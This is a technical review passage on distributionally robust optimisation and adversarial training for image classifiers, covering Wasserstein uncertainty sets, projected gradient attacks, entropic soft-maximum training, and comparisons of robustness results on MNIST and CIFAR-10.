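Many distribution shifts that occur without an attacker are not small changes to each input. For example, moving wildlife cameras changes how often each animal appears, which no $W_\infty$ ball with fixed labels allows. Researchers who want a model to handle such shifts have good reason to look for a wider set.

The driving results suggest that the objection is weaker when the ball is around the scores, because a shift that is large in input space can be moderate on the score scale. When Long and colleagues calibrated on Boston and tested on Singapore, the 90th percentile of the error hardly changed (23.9 and 23.7 metres), though the streets are very different. A ball around the scores is therefore useful for setting a threshold for a finished model, but less useful in training, which changes the scores.

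The usual reply to the objection is that a wider set makes the learner overcautious. Kuhn and colleagues' criticism of planning for the worst single outcome also applies to large sets of distributions. A KL ball just large enough to contain the second hospital, where the error was 11%, also contains distributions on which the same classifier errs 26% of the time. The adversary can ignore the two groups and put the extra weight directly on the patients whom the classifier gets wrong. Similarly, in the iWildCam tests, raising ε or ρ beyond what 90% coverage required only made the prediction sets larger.

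Under the zero-one loss, allowing reweighting or outliers does not change how a set ranks classifiers until their worst-case errors reach 100%. The LP ball adds the same ρ to every classifier's adversarial error, because outliers can carry any label and each classifier is therefore wrong on some possible outlier. A KL adversary does best by scaling up all the misclassified mass by one factor, so the worst-case error depends only on the original error and rises with it. Combining KL reweighting with a hard cap works the same way, starting from the adversarial error. Reweighting and outliers can change the result of training only through the surrogate loss, or through limits on what the adversary may reweight, such as letting it change only the proportions of known groups.

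Outliers already in the training data need a different approach. A corrupted record often has a very high loss, so an adversary who reweights the data will give it more influence over the model. Kuhn and colleagues point out that many estimators from robust statistics instead optimise for the best distribution in the set, which lets the learner discount records that don't fit.

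## How is the worst distribution in the ball computed?

Because the problem separates by input, computing a worst distribution in a $W_\infty$ ball means finding the point of highest loss within ε of each example. For a linear classifier, a formula gives that point. For a neural network, finding it exactly is usually intractable, so the methods below approximate it in different ways.

### Linear classifiers

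Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and the classifier predicts the sign of $w\cdot x+b$. The score $y(w\cdot x+b)$ is positive when the prediction is right, and the usual losses never rise as the score rises. So the attacker wants the lowest possible score, whatever the loss. A change δ to the input alters the score by $y\,w\cdot\delta$, and the largest reduction that the budget allows is ε times the dual norm of $w$:

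$$\|w\|_*=\max_{\|\delta\|\le1}w\cdot\delta.$$

If $g$ is the loss as a function of the score, the adversarial risk is

$$R_\varepsilon=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[g\big(y(w\cdot x+b)-\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)\big].$$

The $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ norms are dual to each other, and the $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual. For example, with weights $w=(3,4)$ and $b=0$, the input (1, −0.45) with label +1 has a score of 1.2 and a logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-\text{score}})$, of 0.26. With ε = 0.2, the worst cases are as follows.

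| Norm of the budget | Dual norm of $w$ | Worst input | Score | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 7 | (0.8, −0.65) | −0.2 | 0.80 |
| $\ell_2$ | 5 | (0.88, −0.61) | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| $\ell_1$ | 4 | (1, −0.65) | 0.4 | 0.51 |

The $\ell_\infty$ attacker moves both features by the full 0.2 and is the only one of the three that changes the prediction. The $\ell_1$ attacker applies its entire perturbation to the feature with the larger weight.

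The worst change depends on the label and on $w$ but not on $x$. In the $\ell_\infty$ case, every input labelled +1 moves by (−0.2, −0.2) and every input labelled −1 by (0.2, 0.2). A worst distribution is therefore the original data with each class shifted towards the other side of the boundary.

### Projected gradient ascent

Inside the ε-ball around an image, a neural network's loss can have many local maxima. Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, plot the loss of a small three-layer network with a single input between −5 and 5. The loss has several peaks, and a straight-line approximation at 0 leads to one that is not the highest. They also cite a proof that finding the exact worst input is NP-hard for networks with ReLU activations, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

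The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014, ignores this difficulty and treats the network as linear near $x$. It adds ε to each pixel where the loss has a positive slope and subtracts ε where the slope is negative, just as in the first row of the table. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which in this setting is really an ascent, does the same in smaller steps. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget it works like this:

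1. Start from the image, usually with some random noise added within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel by a small step τ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip each pixel so that it stays within ε of its original value and within the valid range.
5. Return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

A careful attacker repeats these steps from several random starts. Other norms need a different third step, for which Weigand and colleagues give the general formula. For $\ell_2$, the step is the gradient scaled to length τ, and for $\ell_1$, it changes only the pixels with the steepest slope.

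The random noise matters even in simple cases. For the inputs 0, 1 and 2 with loss $x^2$ and ε = 0.5, PGD moves 1 to 1.5 and 2 to 2.5. But the slope at 0 is zero, so without noise PGD leaves the first input at 0, and the average loss is 2.83 instead of 2.92. Starting from any other point near 0 avoids this, because the slope there isn't zero.

PGD's output is one distribution in the ball, so its average loss is a lower bound on the worst case, and the bound can be loose. *Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (Zheng, Chen and Ren, 2018) reports attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from a group at MIT. At a radius of 8/255, accuracy was 55.63% after a random start and a single step, and 45.09% after 100 steps of PGD. At 16/255, accuracy was 38.80% and 14.59%, respectively. On the group's MNIST network, at a radius of 0.3, accuracy was about 92.5% after one run of PGD and 89.49%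 for the worst of 50 random starts.

Zheng and co-workers describe an experiment in which the MIT group ran PGD from 100,000 random starts and reached many different local maxima, all with similar losses. This suggests that further searching would find little more, though it can't rule out a higher maximum that PGD rarely reaches. An upper bound on the worst loss needs a different argument. For example, if the dual norm of the loss gradient is at most $L$ throughout the ball, then the worst loss is at most $\varphi(x)+L\varepsilon$, where $\varphi(x)$ is again the loss at $x$. For the input 2 above, $L$ is 5 and the bound is 6.5, close to the true worst loss of 6.25. For deep networks, bounds on the gradient tend to be much looser.

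### A soft maximum over the ball

Wang and colleagues change the problem instead of searching harder. In their version the attacker picks a distribution $q$ over the ε-ball around each example and pays a penalty for concentrating it. With the KL divergence as the penalty and $\nu_x$ as the uniform distribution over the ball, the result has a closed form:

$$\max_q\big\{\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim q}[\varphi(x')]-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\nu_x)\big\}=\eta\log\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\nu_x}\big[e^{\varphi(x')/\eta}\big].$$

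A distribution concentrated at a single point has infinite KL divergence from $\nu_x$, so the attacker has to spread the mass. The best $q$ has a density with respect to $\nu_x$ proportional to $e^{\varphi(x')/\eta}$. The right-hand side is a soft maximum of the loss, and averaging it over the data gives the regularised risk.

Imagine a ball in which the losses 1, 2 and 3 each occupy a third of the volume.

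| η | Attacker's weights on 1, 2 and 3 | Soft maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30%, 33%, 37% | 2.03 |
| 1 | 9%, 24%, 67% | 2.31 |
| 0.1 | 0%, 0.005%, 99.995% | 2.89 |

For large η the soft maximum is close to the average loss, 2, and as η shrinks it approaches the true maximum, 3. At η = 1 the attacker's average loss is 2.58, and the penalty subtracts 0.27 from it. Since $q$ puts no mass outside the ball around each data point, the distribution of the attacked data is still in the $W_\infty$ ball, and the regularised risk is another lower bound on the adversarial risk.

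*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the tradeoff more generally. Choosing a distribution of perturbations makes the inner problem linear for any network, but the unknown is then a whole distribution. Some choices smooth this distribution too much, while in the opposite limit it collapses onto a single worst perturbation.

Wang and colleagues recommend either the KL penalty or a quadratic one. The quadratic penalty gives zero weight to points with low losses and is numerically more stable when η is small. Its weights have no closed form, but a short bisection search finds them.

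### Training by sampling

The soft maximum is an average inside a logarithm, so one can estimate it from random points without searching for a maximum. At each training step, the basic algorithm picks an example and draws $m$ points uniformly from its ball. It computes the loss at each point, weights the points in proportion to $e^{\text{loss}/\eta}$, and updates the network using the weighted average of their parameter gradients. It doesn't need gradients with respect to the pixels.

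The estimate is biased low because the logarithm of a sample average is, in expectation, below the logarithm of the true average. In the example with η = 1, the estimate averages 2.00 with one random point and 2.15 with two, while the true value is 2.31. More points reduce the bias but require more computation.

Wang and colleagues avoid most of this computation with a multilevel method. It draws a random level ℓ between 0 and some maximum $L$, where each level is half as likely as the one below it. It then draws $2^\ell$ points and computes the gradient estimate from all of them minus the average of the estimates from the two halves. At level 0, it uses the estimate from the single point. Dividing the result by the level's probability gives an estimate with the same expected value as the estimate from $2^L$ points. With $L=7$, as in their image experiments, the method has the bias of a 128-point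 estimate but draws only about four points per step on average.

If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, the multilevel method gets within δ of the lowest regularised risk after drawing about $\delta^{-2}$ points, up to logarithmic factors, while the basic algorithm needs about $\delta^{-3}$. The guarantee is weaker for neural networks, because their loss is not convex in the parameters. With the KL penalty and a bounded loss whose slope and curvature in the parameters are limited, about $\delta^{-4}$ points are enough to reach parameters where the gradient is roughly of size δ, though these may not be the best parameters.

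In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Regularized Robust Optimization*, Piat, Fadili and colleagues use a closely related method. They approximate a distributionally robust problem by a pointwise one, smooth the maximum with an entropic penalty, and estimate the smoothed maximum by random sampling. Their algorithm also converges without requiring convexity or concavity.

All these guarantees concern the regularised problem for a fixed η. Because the original problem is NP-hard, the difficulty must reappear as η shrinks, and it does so in the sampling. If only a share $s$ of the ball has the highest loss, the soft maximum can fall short of the true maximum by as much as $\eta\log(1/s)$, and random points will seldom land in that share. In high dimensions $s$ is tiny. For a 784-pixel image, a cube with half the side length of the $\ell_\infty$ ball fills only $2^{-784}$ of the ball's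 volume, which makes $\eta\log(1/s)$ about 543η.

### Does the soft maximum train robust models?

Wang and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and on two datasets in the same format, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and Kuzushiji-MNIST (cursive Japanese characters). They set ε to 0.45 and η to 0.9, and compared the method with ordinary training and with adversarial training using one or 15 gradient steps. Their networks made fewer errors than all three alternatives under random noise and 15-step gradient attacks, in both the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms. The difference was clearest when the perturbations were large.

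It is not clear why this works so well, because at these settings the soft maximum can be far below the maximum. Suppose the loss is linear near an image and has a slope of 0.01 in each of 784 pixels. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with ε = 0.45 can raise the loss by 3.53, while the soft maximum with η = 0.9 rises by only 0.003. The paper's analysis for small ε and η explains the gap. The regularised risk adds the same penalty on the dual norm of the gradient as the $W_\infty$ ball when ε is much larger than η, but when ε is much smaller than η it adds a far weaker penalty, on the variance of the loss under random perturbations. The method may therefore be closer to training on noisy images than to training on worst cases. Stronger attacks with many restarts would be a useful check on the results.

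In their second experiment, Wang and colleagues use a standard control task in which a program learns to balance a pole on a moving cart. The robust version replaces the estimated value of the next state with a soft worst case over nearby states. They trained both versions under normal physics and then changed the physics. The scores are averages over ten trials, and higher is better.

| Test conditions | Ordinary learning | Robust learning |
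|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 469 | 487 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 188 | 394 |
| Pole half as long | 356 | 443 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 271 | 418 |

The gains are large, but the comparison includes no unregularised $W_\infty$ method, so they are evidence for robust training in general rather than for the soft maximum.

A third experiment, on setting prices from customer data, does include that comparison. Over 50 trials, the regularised method earned more than the unregularised one, which generally did worse than ordinary training. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difficulty of solving the unregularised problem. It may also be because they measured average revenue under the true distribution, and a policy that guards against the exact worst case could do badly on that measure even if it were computed perfectly.

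### Signed steps as steepest ascent

If PGD isn't guaranteed to find the worst point, what does it compute? Weigand and colleagues answer this by letting the step size τ shrink to zero. The zigzag of signed steps then approaches a continuous curve $u(t)$ that starts at the original input and satisfies

$$\|u'(t)\|\le1,\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\varphi(u(t))\ge\|\nabla\varphi(u(t))\|_*.$$

The first condition limits the curve's speed to 1. At that speed, the loss can't rise faster than the dual norm of its gradient, so the second condition requires the loss to rise as fast as possible. PGD with finite steps is an Euler discretisation of this curve, which follows it in short straight moves, each in the current best direction. Unlike ordinary gradient ascent, which slows down as the slope flattens, the curve typically keeps its full speed until it reaches a local maximum, where it stops abruptly.

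The speed limit keeps the curve within ε of its starting point up to time ε, so PGD needs no clipping if its steps add up to no more than ε. In practice, attacks run longer than that and do clip. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, Weigand and colleagues prove that a signed step followed by clipping reaches a best point, under the linear approximation, among those within τ of the current point and ε of the original. This fails for $\ell_2$, because projecting back onto the ball can miss the best point that satisfies both limits. Their theorem for longer runs therefore covers only $\ell_\infty$.

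The theorem also assumes that the loss is continuously differentiable in the input and that its gradient is Lipschitz. Smooth activations can satisfy this, but ReLU networks generally don't, since their gradients jump. Convergence holds only along some sequence of ever smaller step sizes, partly because the limiting curve need not be unique. For example, if the loss depends on only one pixel, an $\ell_\infty$ curve may change the other pixels or leave them unchanged. With loss $x^2$, a curve starting at 0 may go left, go right or stay at 0.

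When a distribution moves at bounded speed in the $W_\infty$ distance, its motion can be described by a collection of paths, one for each bit of mass. Weigand and colleagues prove that the distribution follows a curve of steepest ascent for the expected loss exactly when almost every path is a curve of steepest ascent for the loss itself. For ordinary finite-dimensional inputs, this holds if the loss is continuously differentiable and its gradient is bounded. They then adapt the result to adversarial training by setting the distance between points with different labels to infinity and stopping the motion at time ε, which keeps the distribution within the ball.

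But steepest ascent is greedy, so the curve can end at a distribution that is not the worst. Suppose all the data lie at 0, ε is 1, and the loss has a low peak at 0.2 and a high peak at −0.9. If the loss increases to the right at 0, the whole distribution moves to the low peak and stays there.

### Attacking the whole distribution at once

Several researchers have tried to find better attacks by moving the inputs jointly. Zheng and colleagues objected that PGD attacks each input separately, so it does not directly optimise the distribution. Their Distributionally Adversarial Attack is based on a gradient flow in $W_2$ and an objective equal to the expected loss plus a reward, of strength $c$, for moving the distribution away from a reference distribution. In practice the attack is PGD with a modified gradient. For each image in a batch of 100 to 200, it adds two terms to the image's own loss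 gradient: an average of the other images' gradients, weighted towards similar images, and a term that pushes similar images apart. With $c=0$, or a batch of one, the method reduces to PGD.

| Adversarially trained network | Radius | Random starts | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under the joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 50 | 89.49% | 88.79% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 | 10 | 68.54% | 65.70% |
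| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | none | 45.09% | 44.98% |

The joint attack took first place on the MIT group's public leaderboards, but the difference in the table for CIFAR-10 is 11 images out of 10,000. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the photographs are too complex and too sparse for a batch to represent their distribution.

These gains don't mean that a joint attacker is more powerful. The method clips every image to within the usual distance of the original, so a pointwise attacker could have used each of the images it produced. Error rates are averages, and for averages the $W_\infty$ problem separates by input. PGD had simply missed some points that it was allowed to reach. (The objective that guides the attack is different, since its reward depends on the whole distribution and does not split into separate contributions.)

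Joint moves can still improve the search. With the inputs 0, 1 and 2 and loss $x^2$, PGD without noise leaves 0 where it is because the gradient there is zero. Under the joint attack, its neighbours almost always move it away from 0. Its own gradient then moves it to 0.5 or −0.5, and the average loss reaches its maximum of 2.92. Something similar may happen with images whose own gradients are close to zero, but extra random starts could also help with many of those.

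In 2021, Regniez, Gidel and Berard treated adversarial training as a distributionally robust problem with a $W_\infty$ constraint. They added an entropic penalty before Wang and colleagues did. They sampled the attacks with Langevin Monte Carlo, which adds random noise to gradient steps and so visits high-loss regions more often than uniform sampling does. The mass still moves separately around each input.

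More recent work tries to exploit the geometry of transport. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) considers an adversary who pays a Wasserstein penalty for moving the data, and criticises existing methods for updating each sample independently or relying on entropic substitutes. Once the weight of the penalty is fixed, this problem also separates by input, so the geometry can guide the search but cannot raise the maximum.

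A stronger reason to treat the inputs together is to learn an attack that can be reused on new inputs. *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space* (2025) points out that a worst distribution built from a training set contains only perturbed copies of the training examples, so it provides no attacks on other inputs, and proposes learning a transport map instead. On the training set, a learned map that moves no input farther than ε can at best match attacks computed separately for each input, but it can perturb a new input without a new search.

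## Does training against a Wasserstein-1 or Wasserstein-2 adversary give more robust models?

Models trained against a Wasserstein-1 or Wasserstein-2 adversary are usually not much more robust to the standard pointwise attack than models from ordinary adversarial training. Since 2017 researchers have reported gains of up to several percentage points, but many of these shrink when the network is larger or training stops at a well-chosen point, and in one early comparison ordinary adversarial training did better.

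One should expect small gains. Ordinary adversarial training minimises the worst loss over the $W_\infty$ ball around the training data, which is the pointwise adversary's loss. If this minimisation were exact, no other method would have a lower pointwise loss on the training set. Training against a finite-$p$ adversary limits the pointwise loss, because the worst loss over a $W_p$ ball is at least as high, but it also guards against distributions that a pointwise test never uses. A finite-$p$ method can therefore do better on the pointwise test only indirectly, for example because its attacks are easier to compute or because the resulting network generalises better.

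### A price instead of a limit

In 2017, Aman Sinha, Hongseok Namkoong and John Duchi wanted a version of adversarial training whose inner problem a computer can solve reliably. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, they drop the limit on distance and make the attacker pay for every move. With squared Euclidean distance, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{x'}\big\{\ell(f(x'),y)-\lambda\|x'-x\|^2\big\}\Big].$$

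This is the expectation in the dual formula for a $W_2$ ball, except that λ is fixed in advance. The radius is then the distance the attacker chooses given that λ.

The penalty term helps because it curves downwards everywhere. If the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the loss curves upwards at a rate of at most $L$, while the penalty term curves downwards at a rate of $2\lambda$. When $\lambda>L/2$, the penalized loss is therefore strongly concave, so it has a single peak that gradient ascent finds quickly. For the loss $x^2$, $L$ is 2, so any $\lambda$ above 1 is enough, including the multiplier of 3.58 for the $W_2$ ball of radius 0.5.

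For less well-behaved losses, the same condition makes the attacker weak. At the attacker's best point, the slope of the loss equals the slope of the penalty, which is $2\lambda$ times the distance moved. If the loss is nowhere steeper than $G$, the attacker therefore moves less than $G/L$. For the loss $\sin(10x)$, $G$ is 10 and $L$ is 100, so every input moves less than 0.1. An input at the bottom of a trough does not move at all, although a pointwise attacker with ε = 0.32 would move it to the nearest peak, 0.31 away.

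*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) raises this objection for real networks. Known upper bounds on the slope of AlexNet, an older image classifier, are around a million, and bounding the curvature is generally no easier. Guaranteeing concavity requires a penalty so large that the attacked images stay close to the originals, and training then differs little from ordinary training on clean data.

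ReLU networks never meet the condition, because their gradients jump. Sinha and colleagues therefore used a smooth activation function, and on MNIST they found the inner problem strongly concave for 98% of the training images. Where the inner maximum is exact, it also gives an upper bound on the pointwise loss. A move of length at most ε costs at most $\lambda\varepsilon^2$, so on any test set the average worst loss within ε is at most $\lambda\varepsilon^2$ plus the average penalised loss. PGD only ever gives a lower bound. (The certificate is for the loss, though, and it is tight only for small ε.)

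A network trained with a penalty on how far the attacker moves each image was compared on MNIST with networks trained on capped $\ell_2$ attacks. The cap was set to the root-mean-square distance moved by the penalised attacker. All the networks had at least 99% clean accuracy. Under 15-step PGD attacks in the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms, over a range of radii, the penalised network was the most robust. With half the penalty, the inner problem stopped being strongly concave for more than 10% of the images, and the differences between the methods became less clear. Against networks trained with $\ell_\infty$ caps and a large budget, the penalised network did better on small perturbations and worse on large ones, especially in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The penalty therefore improved robustness to pointwise attacks too, but mainly for perturbations small enough for the theory to apply.

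### Sharing a budget across batches

Staib and Jegelka kept the radius and faced a different problem. A finite-$p$ adversary divides one budget over the whole training set, but training handles only a small batch at a time. Their algorithm stores an individual budget $\varepsilon_i$ for every training example, starting at ε, and then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch and pool the stored budgets of its examples.
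2. Attack the batch jointly within the pooled budget, so that examples can trade distance with one another.
3. Store the distance that each example moved as its new $\varepsilon_i$.
4. Update the network on the attacked batch.

The fastest version treats the loss as linear, so steeper examples move farther, as in the first-order attack described earlier, but the difference shrinks as $p$ grows. Suppose a batch has two examples with slopes 1 and 3, and ε is 0.1. Under $W_2$, they move 0.045 and 0.134. Under $W_7$, they move 0.089 and 0.107, which is close to the pointwise attack. When Staib and Jegelka raised $p$ from 2 to 7 in training, the stored budgets likewise clustered around 0.1, and the networks' robustness approached that of one-step pointwise training.

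They trained on MNIST with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1 and tested with a 15-step iterated sign attack at radii up to 0.2. The network trained on the iterated pointwise attack made the fewest errors. One-step pointwise training did about as well as their multi-step $W_2$ method, and both did better than the one-step $W_2$ method and the penalty method of Sinha and colleagues. Iterated pointwise training also did best against $\ell_2$ attacks, even though only the penalty method used that norm in training.

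Staib and Jegelka offer two explanations. Their algorithm may not have found the best $W_2$ solution, or resisting the stronger adversary may raise the network's pointwise loss. The second is what we would expect from the argument at the start of this section. The attacks were also probably too large for the penalty method, which may explain its poor results. An $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1 allows a Euclidean change of up to 2.8 on an MNIST image, and the images have an average Euclidean length of 9.2.

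### A soft limit on each input

By 2022 pointwise training had improved, so a fair comparison had to include the newer methods. One, TRADES, adds to the ordinary loss on the clean image a penalty on the difference between the network's predictions for the clean and attacked images. Bui, Le and colleagues (2022) brought such methods into Wasserstein DRO in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*. Because the TRADES loss depends on both versions of an image, they give the adversary two copies of each image, along with its label, and treat any change to the label or the second copy as an infinite distance.

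For the first copy of each image, Bui and colleagues start with a cost that equals the distance moved up to ε and is infinite beyond that. The adversary's budget is an average cost of ε. Since no image can move farther than ε, the average can't exceed the budget, and the adversary can move every image to its worst point within ε. Bui and colleagues prove this way that TRADES, ordinary adversarial training and a related method called MART are all special cases of their framework.

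They then soften the limit by letting the cost rise steeply beyond ε but stay finite (on CIFAR-10, at their recommended setting, it rises about 64 times as fast as it does below ε). During training, the multiplier λ also rises when the average cost in a batch exceeds ε and falls when the average is lower, so the distance one image moves depends partly on the other images in the batch.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. AWP perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training.

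| Network | Training method | Hard limit | Soft limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller network, 1,000 test images | Ordinary adversarial | 42.5% | 44.8% |
| | TRADES | 49.1% | 49.9% |
| | MART | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Wide ResNet, 10,000 test images | Ordinary adversarial | 52.12% | 52.98% |
| | TRADES | 53.82% | 54.45% |
| | AWP | 53.91% | 54.40% |

The soft limit gives higher accuracy in every comparison, but by less than one point on the larger network. With 1,000 test images, the standard error of a single accuracy figure is about 1.6 points, so the first three rows are weak evidence of the size of the gain.

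Part of the soft limit's gain comes from slightly larger perturbations. By the end of training, 78% of the pixels had moved beyond ε, though none exceeded it by more than a tenth of ε. To check this explanation, Bui and colleagues raised the hard limit in ordinary training from 0.031 to 0.034. Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 rose from 46.0% to 46.7%, but raising the limit further to 0.037 lowered it to 44.9%. The soft limit reached 48.9%, so it must also help in some other way.

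Liu and colleagues later repeated the comparison with three training runs per method. Under 10-step PGD at the same radius, the soft limit raised accuracy at the best point in training by only 0.3 points on a ResNet-18 (53.23% against 52.91%) and 0.2 points on a Wide ResNet. These gains are about as large as the variation between runs.

Bui and colleagues found a much larger effect on MNIST. They trained networks at a radius of 0.3 and attacked them with PGD at 0.4. Accuracy was 0.6% for TRADES and 94.5% for its soft-limit version. PGD can fail when a network's gradients are uninformative, so the result at 0.4 needs confirmation from other attacks. At the training radius, where they also ran AutoAttack, the gain was 1.3 points.

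### Fine-tuning networks that are already robust

Training from scratch against a $W_2$ adversary may sacrifice pointwise robustness, so one can start with a network that already has it. In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) took five Wide ResNets from RobustBench and trained each for up to 20 more epochs on CIFAR-10. They used the TRADES loss but replaced its pointwise attack with the $W_2$ attack they had published in 2023. The attack took 20 steps and had a radius of 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. To reduce overfitting, they either reset the last layer and trained only that layer, or added a little noise to all the weights before training.

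Like Staib and Jegelka, they have to divide a global budget among batches. At every step, they estimate the root-mean-square slope of the attack loss from a random tenth of the training set, instead of storing a budget for each image. A batch whose slope is twice this estimate gets twice the radius.

The next table gives accuracy before and after fine-tuning, under 20-step attacks at a radius of 8/255. The row labels are the names of the researchers who trained the original networks.

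| Original network | Extra training data | Clean | Pointwise attack | $W_2$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, 2019 (TRADES) | None | 84.92 → 83.71% | 57.05 → 59.99% | 42.99 → 50.53% |
| Chen and Lee, 2024 | None | 86.54 → 85.44% | 60.14 → 62.12% | 43.76 → 53.42% |
| Gowal, 2020 | Real images | 89.48 → 85.93% | 66.44 → 63.39% | 50.99 → 52.14% |
| Cui, 2023 | 20 million synthetic images | 92.16 → 88.88% | 70.92 → 68.71% | 53.16 → 58.02% |
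| Wang, 2023 | 20 million synthetic images | 92.44 → 91.45% | 70.62 → 69.19% | 52.14 → 55.93% |

In all five networks, accuracy under the $W_2$ attack rose and clean accuracy fell. Pointwise accuracy rose for the two networks that had been trained only on CIFAR-10 and fell for the three that had been trained on more data. Bai and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning on the original 50,000 images alone, which seems plausible.

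The $W_2$ gains were measured with the same kind of attack used in training. Le and colleagues found much more damaging $W_2$ attacks than this one, so a network could learn to resist one $W_2$ attack and remain vulnerable to others.

The pointwise gains are uncertain too. The test used PGD with cross-entropy, which is weaker than AutoAttack. Bui and colleagues list the 2019 TRADES network at 53.08% under AutoAttack, four points below its PGD score here, a difference larger than the gain from fine-tuning. There was also no control network with 20 extra epochs of pointwise training, so it is hard to know whether the $W_2$ adversary or the extra training helped.

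### Can a wider set prevent robust overfitting?

Liu and colleagues, who blame robust overfitting on statistical error, build their larger uncertainty set in two stages. If $P_n$ is the training set, a distribution $Q$ belongs to the set when some intermediate distribution $M$ satisfies

$$W_p(P_n,M)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{KL}(M\,\|\,Q)\le\gamma.$$

The KL balls described earlier take the arguments of the KL divergence in the opposite order, so they can only reweight existing points. Here $Q$ may also put mass where $M$ has none, so the set can contain the true distribution. If the data have a density, no reweighting of a training set could produce that distribution.

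They prove that, with high probability, the adversarial risk on the true distribution at radius ε is no higher than the worst training loss over the set with Wasserstein radius ε + σ. This holds for all network parameters at once, and the loss need not be Lipschitz. The probability is at least

$$1-e^{-\gamma n}\Big(\frac4\delta\Big)^{m},\qquad \delta=\Big(\frac{\sigma}{D+1}\Big)^p,$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between two possible inputs and $m$ is the number of balls of radius δ that it takes to cover all of them.

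But $m$ is enormous for images. Liu and colleagues use γ = 0.1 and $p=1$, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. With σ = 8/255 and $\ell_\infty$ distances, the probability is positive only if roughly 900 balls of radius 0.016 can cover every possible image. Even if image data have far fewer effective dimensions than pixels, about 26 for CIFAR-10 as they argue, cutting each dimension in half makes 67 million pieces, so the theorem guarantees nothing about these networks.

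They also treat training as a game between the learner and the adversary. If the set of parameters is compact and the loss satisfies mild continuity and growth conditions, an optimal model exists, and so does a worst distribution for that model. If the loss is also convex in the parameters, which it isn't for neural networks, it makes no difference who moves first.

In practice, they attack each batch with the soft limit of Bui and colleagues, then give more weight to the attacked examples with the highest loss. In a batch of two with γ = 0.1, the harder example's weight can rise from 50% to 71%. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and attacked them at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. The comparison includes an older method that similarly reweights ordinary pointwise attacks.

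| Training method | Best epoch, 10-step PGD | Last epoch, 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial | 52.91% | 45.16% | 41.62% |
| Ordinary, reweighted | 51.23% | 47.32% | 41.99% |
| Soft limit | 53.23% | 46.60% | 42.81% |
| Soft limit, reweighted | 51.95% | 48.58% | 44.06% |

The AutoAttack figures appear to be for the last epoch. By then, the new method is ahead of ordinary training by 2.4 points, so its gain survives the strongest pointwise test. It also loses only 3.4 points after its best epoch, where ordinary training loses 7.8. Most of that improvement seems to come from the reweighting, since the reweighted pointwise method loses only 3.9. (On CIFAR-100, however, reweighting the pointwise attacks hardly helped.)

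But early stopping also avoids robust overfitting. At its best epoch, ordinary adversarial training reached 52.91%, higher than the new method reached at any epoch. The same is true of a Wide ResNet (55.64% against 53.87%) and of CIFAR-100 (29.37% against 28.95%). The wider set is therefore useful mainly to someone who can't hold back data to decide when to stop.

### Attacks that waste distance

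Finite-$p$ training might also fall short because its attacks are poor. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* explores this idea for the $W_2$ penalty, using a property that every optimal attack has.

Take two inputs on a line, at 0 and 1, and an attack that moves 0 to 1.5 and 1 to −0.5. The squared distances add up to 4.5. Swapping the two destinations gives the same attacked distribution, and therefore the same expected loss, but the squared distances now add up to only 0.5. The original attack paid for distance it didn't need. An attack map $T$ is cyclically monotone if no such exchange, among any number of inputs, lowers the total squared distance. For two inputs $a$ and $b$ this means

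$$(T(a)-T(b))\cdot(a-b)\ge0.$$

An optimal attack under a $W_2$ penalty must be cyclically monotone, since otherwise reassigning the same perturbed points among the original inputs would lower the penalty without changing the loss. Any other attack falls short of the optimum by at least λ times the average squared distance that such a reassignment could remove.

If the steps are small enough, running gradient ascent separately from each input preserves this property on a line, but not always in the plane. The paper gives an example with λ = 3 and a loss that has peaks of height 200 at (6, 2) and 500 at (−6, −2). Ascent takes the input (−1, 1) to (2.17, 1.98), near the lower peak, and (1, −1) to (−3.96, −2.00), near the higher one. The product in the condition above is about −4.3, so the attack is not cyclically monotone. The attacker's average loss minus penalty is about 259. Exchanging the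 destinations raises it to 272, and sending both inputs to the destination near the higher peak raises it to 403.

Most of the improvement in this example therefore comes from finding a better peak, and only a little from removing the waste. This makes sense because the problem separates by input for a fixed λ, so an attacker who found the best point for each input would automatically get a cyclically monotone map.

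The paper proposes two remedies. In the first, multi-start particle ascent, each input in a batch can switch to the best destination that ascent has found from any of the others, and the ascent then continues from there. If the data have positive density everywhere, this method comes arbitrarily close to the best attack as the batch grows, for any λ. The second remedy learns a single attack map for all inputs as the gradient of a convex function. Such gradients are always cyclically monotone, and one type of neural network can represent only convex functions.

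The CIFAR-10 test used pointwise attacks with an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5.

| Training method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Training time |
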